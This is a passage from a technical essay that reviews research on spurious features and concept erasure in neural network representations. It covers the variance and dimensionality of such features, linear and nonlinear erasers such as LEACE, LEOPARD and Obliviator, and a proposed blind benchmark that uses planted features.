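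However, an easy feature isn't necessarily spurious. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Accuracy was poor when bird and background conflicted, much as in the usual task. A frozen model produces the same vectors for both tasks, so no part of the space can be characteristic of spurious features in general. Known confounders don't always have a large variance either. In MiniLM's embeddings of court summaries, the first principal component captured almost none of the difference between sources.

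### How the groups spread out

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, balancing the task classes during training where necessary. They computed a covariance matrix for each group and, within each class, divided the largest eigenvalue of the minority group's matrix by that of the majority group's. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, so a ratio above 1 means that the minority group varies more along its leading direction than the majority group does along its own.

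The ratio was at least 1 for every class on all four datasets, except in one of the three runs for one CelebA class. The class with the largest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. The pattern holds only within a class, because a majority group in one class can be more spread out than a minority group in another.

The result shows how much the images vary once the bird and the background are fixed. It doesn't locate the spurious feature, because every image in a group has the same recorded background, so the difference between land and water contributes nothing to the group's covariance matrix. One possible explanation for the result is that the network has learned to represent the common combinations more consistently than the rare ones.

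The result is also hard to use without group labels. Suppose 5% of a class are exceptions, and their variance along some direction is twice that of the other examples. They raise the class's variance along that direction by only 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between directions.

Searching for the spurious feature within each class prevents the task label from producing the largest split, but runs into a similar problem. Suppose the average representations of images with land and water backgrounds are a distance D apart. If half of the class has each background, the background adds 0.25D² to the variance. If only 5% of the class has the less common background, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × D², or about 0.05D². A stronger spurious correlation therefore makes the feature less visible within a class, while making a classifier more likely to rely on it.

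### Few or many dimensions

How many dimensions must be deleted depends on what counts as removal. Linear guardedness requires deleting at most one direction for a concept with two values. Hiding the concept from a neural network can require deleting hundreds, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* found using LEOPARD. This method learns an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of representations, not only its average, as similar as possible across the concept's values. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The results below come from a version that applies LEACE first. Utility means correlation with human judgements of word similarity for GloVe and task accuracy for the others.

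| Representations and concept | Dimensions kept | Probe accuracy before and after | Chance | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 125 of 300 | 100% → 51.8% | 50% | 0.70 → 0.64 |
| BERT biographies, gender | 150 of 768 | 99.4% → 55.9% | 53.5% | 80.0% → 65.5% |
| BERT biographies, gender | 50 of 768 | 99.4% → 54.1% | 53.5% | 80.0% → 54.1% |
| Tweets, race | 15 of 300 | 88.0% → 57.2% | 50% | 75.8% → 70.2% |

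In the BERT biographies, LEOPARD had to delete more than 600 dimensions to bring a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender close to chance. That number partly reflects the limits of orthogonal projection, so it doesn't show that gender fills 600 dimensions. An orthogonal projection can only delete a direction entirely, even if gender has just a slight effect on it. A newer nonlinear eraser achieved similar gender leakage with much better accuracy at predicting professions.

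Even linear removal may require erasing several directions when a concept has many values. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) notes growing evidence that networks don't always represent a feature along a single line. It identifies twelve features related to months in a large sparse autoencoder and shows that combinations of such features can form more complex geometric structures. Months are not a spurious feature in these experiments, but if a shortcut had a similar structure, a judge who rejected one of its twelve features would leave the other eleven in place.

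Some erasers change individual coordinates instead of directions. For these, how well the feature aligns with the coordinates matters more than how many dimensions it spans. Darbinyan and colleagues used outlines of the birds to measure how strongly each coordinate responded to bird and background pixels. Keeping the coordinates that responded most to the bird raised worst-group accuracy in ResNet-50 and RegNetY, but not in DINOv2. Randomly rotating the space made the procedure work considerably worse in the first two models, particularly when it kept few coordinates, so their axes were partly aligned with the distinction between bird and background.

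NeuronTune deletes whole coordinates and NSF shrinks them, so both should work better on models like ResNet-50 than on models like DINOv2. This is an inference, since Darbinyan and colleagues tested neither method.

### The angle to the task features

JSE assumes that task and concept directions are perpendicular. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out what happens when two features are not. Suppose a linear map must keep feature A's direction exactly and delete feature B's, and the angle between them is θ. The map then has to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

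1 / sin θ

The factor is 1 at 90°, 2 at 30° and 5.8 at 10°. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can keep one and delete the other. In the earlier example, SPLINCE had to keep (1, 0.9) and delete (0.9, 1), which are about 6° apart. SPLINCE's matrix amplifies by 9.5, the same factor the formula gives, so no other linear map could have kept the first direction and deleted the second with less amplification.

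Samanta and colleagues also studied the worst case in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They fixed A and B in opposite directions on one axis. Each feature appeared independently in 10% of the inputs. Across 30 such models, LEACE reduced the AUC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502 and raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. Always predicting that A is absent would give an error of about 0.041, so the model could no longer reconstruct A at all.

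Such pairs can also arise through training. When Samanta and colleagues let the autoencoder learn its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. The count rose to 116 of 240 with the strongest setting of a mechanism that stopped A and B from occurring together. The mechanism also changed how common the features were, so the increase may not be due to co-occurrence alone. Spurious correlations could produce such pairs too. For example, waterbirds and forest backgrounds rarely occur together, so a network trained on such images might place them at opposite ends of one axis, where no linear eraser could separate them.

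The pretrained models on Waterbirds were not that bad. Darbinyan and colleagues found that removing the background was not straightforward even with a background label for every image and an outline of every bird. They suspected that bird and background were mixed linearly, so that another linear map could separate them. They therefore trained an autoencoder that maps each representation z to three parts: z_y for the bird, z_c for the background, and z_n for everything else. It minimises

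CE(ŷ, y) + CE(ĉ, c) + 10‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 HSIC(z_y, z_c)

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses for predicting the bird from z_y and the background from z_c. The third is the reconstruction error. The last is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures both linear and nonlinear dependence between two variables. The training images are upsampled to give all four groups equal weight. Otherwise, the last term would penalise the correlation between bird and background in the data.

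Classifiers trained on z_y did much better than those trained on the whole representation. With DINOv2, using the 20 leading components of z_y raised worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 94.0%, close to the 94.6% from training with balanced backgrounds. PCA had failed on the original representation but helped here, probably because the encoder had already shrunk the background.

The encoder is linear, so any linear classifier on z_y is also a linear classifier on z. DINOv2's representation must therefore already have contained a direction that distinguishes the birds well on both backgrounds, but ordinary training on the biased images did not find it. Bird and background therefore did not lie on the same line, though Darbinyan and colleagues did not measure the angle between them. They also don't report a classifier trained directly on the upsampled images, so some of the improvement may come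 from the balancing and not from the autoencoder. With ResNet-50, even using all three parts together beat the original representation by about six points. This surprised them, and they suggest that the encoder happened to lose some of the spurious information.

### The layer and the form

There is little evidence about which layers contain spurious features. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) breaks an image's representation down into contributions from network components such as attention heads. For each of several models, it selected the ten components most associated with "location" but not with "bird" and replaced their contributions with their averages over the Waterbirds dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model, and average accuracy also rose. This suggests that at least some of the background information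 is concentrated in a few components. But the method uses the words "location" and "bird" to choose the components, and its success doesn't show that the others contain no background information.

The evidence is that a linear probe can often read a property from a network's activations whether or not the network uses it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) gave each FashionMNIST clothing image one of ten colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with the label. A linear probe could read the colour from the network's intermediate activations even when the colour was random and so useless for the task. When the probe was instead applied to vectors derived from how the network responds to changes in its input, it could read the colour only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and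 more* reports that a linear probe recovered its easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. A linear eraser can remove such features if someone knows which ones to remove, but linear readability does not indicate which features are spurious.

A feature can also seem to have disappeared while the network still contains it. Samanta and colleagues trained the second half of their autoencoder to stop outputting B, while keeping the representation fixed. The AUC of B's output fell to 0.505, but restoring the output's original bias alone raised it to 0.815. B still raised the output's score, but training had lowered the bias so far that the score was rarely above zero, and the ReLU sets negative scores to zero. So a feature that no longer affects the predictions may become active again after further training.

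Training only on the 15 other outputs, with the representation free to change, shrank B's contribution from 0.2 to 0.0025. A linear probe's AUC for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508, but gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible classifier, still reached 0.718. This remaining signal was fragile, since adding a small amount of noise to the representation lowered the trees' AUC to 0.506.

B shrank because it was independent of the other features and so only interfered with their reconstruction. When Samanta and colleagues set B to zero in the inputs, it no longer interfered, and the encoder's weights for B stayed at 0.2. A spurious feature, by contrast, helps to predict the label during training, so we shouldn't expect ordinary training to weaken it in the same way.

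### What nonlinear erasers remove

Linear guardedness only requires the average representation to be the same for every value of the concept. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for all images with a land background, and is 1 for half of the images with a water background and −1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged, but its absolute value identifies the background perfectly. This matters if a neural network processes the representation or the aim is to hide the concept.

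Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to remove this kind of information with HSIC. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of two variables. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the variables are independent. Earlier kernel methods applied a fixed nonlinear map and then a linear eraser, which protects only against classifiers that are linear after that same map. Obliviator instead repeats two steps:

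1. Train a neural network to transform the representations, reducing their HSIC with the concept label while keeping a high HSIC with the original representations and, if available, the task labels.
2. Find functions of the new representations that covary strongly with the information to keep but have no covariance with functions of the concept. Use the values of these functions as the input to the next round.

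On three datasets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance, while the best earlier method in each test left it 8 to 14 points above chance.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler objective. An encoder turns each representation x into a vector z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between z and the label. Because the decoder receives the label, z needs to contain everything in x except the concept. Giving the decoder a different label produces a version of x with a different concept value. A related technique reduced the toxicity score of a language model's output from 0.163 to 0.074, although the text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

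The next table shows their comparison on Bias in Bios, where the concept is gender. The lower Obliviator figure is generally for the version without task labels, and the higher one is for the version with them.

| Language model | Probe accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
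| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

With BERT, accuracy on professions is about 80% before erasure. The new method lowers it by about six points, and Obliviator lowers it by about 20. These are Simai and colleagues' own measurements, and the LLaMA row still has substantial leakage. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduces accuracy less with LLaMA and DeepSeek than with BERT. They conclude that the loss depends on how a model represents gender and profession, not only on how the two are related in the world.

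Both papers call a method "unsupervised" if it doesn't use task labels. Such a method still needs a concept label for every training example, and an unnoticed spurious feature has no such labels.

Simai and colleagues' guarantees also require everything worth preserving to be independent of the concept, which is false when the concept is spuriously correlated with the task. They acknowledge that it is then impossible to erase the concept perfectly and preserve everything else of value perfectly, but report that in a simulation, small violations of independence cause only small losses.

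Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced task performance more when they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in a set of tweets. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence. But the correlation would cause some of this loss even if the estimates were exact.

A nonlinear eraser could in principle use a proxy label. With unlimited data, random errors in the proxy would be harmless, as they are for LEACE. The errors turn the two distributions to be matched into different mixtures of the true ones, and these mixtures can be equal only if the true distributions are. But the eraser has to remove everything that predicts the proxy. If the proxy partly copies the task label, that includes nonlinear information about the task that LEACE would have left.

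### Searching for a feature nobody has labelled

Almost all of these measurements required someone to know and label the spurious feature first. These features are often large. The background fills much of a Waterbirds photograph, and probes could identify gender in the biographies almost perfectly. People are more likely to notice such features, so measurements on known features can't rule out that those that remain unnoticed have less variance, occupy different layers or lie closer to the task.

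A blind search for planted features would be a better test. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* planted a feature of known strength, but its probe used the colour labels. In a blind version, one team would add a feature to a set of images and train a classifier on them. A second team would receive the classifier, the images and the task labels, but no description of the feature, and would submit an eraser. The first team would use its hidden labels to measure leakage, worst-group accuracy and utility.

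The planted features should vary in at least three ways:

- Strength, from a tint that is barely visible to one that is obvious.
- Dimension, from a single mark to one of twenty different logos that all indicate the same class.
- Correlation with the task label, from 60% to 100%.

The first team would also use its labels to measure each feature's variance, dimension, angle and layer in the trained network. The results could show how the chance of finding a feature depends on these properties. Adding a vector directly to the representations would be easier, but it would impose the linear form that the experiment is meant to test.

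Each setting would need many datasets. If the second team failed on all 30 datasets with a particular kind of feature, its true success rate would probably be below 10%. Some datasets should contain no planted feature, to show how often the team deletes something harmless. A program could choose each feature at random from a long list that the second team never sees, to make guessing harder.
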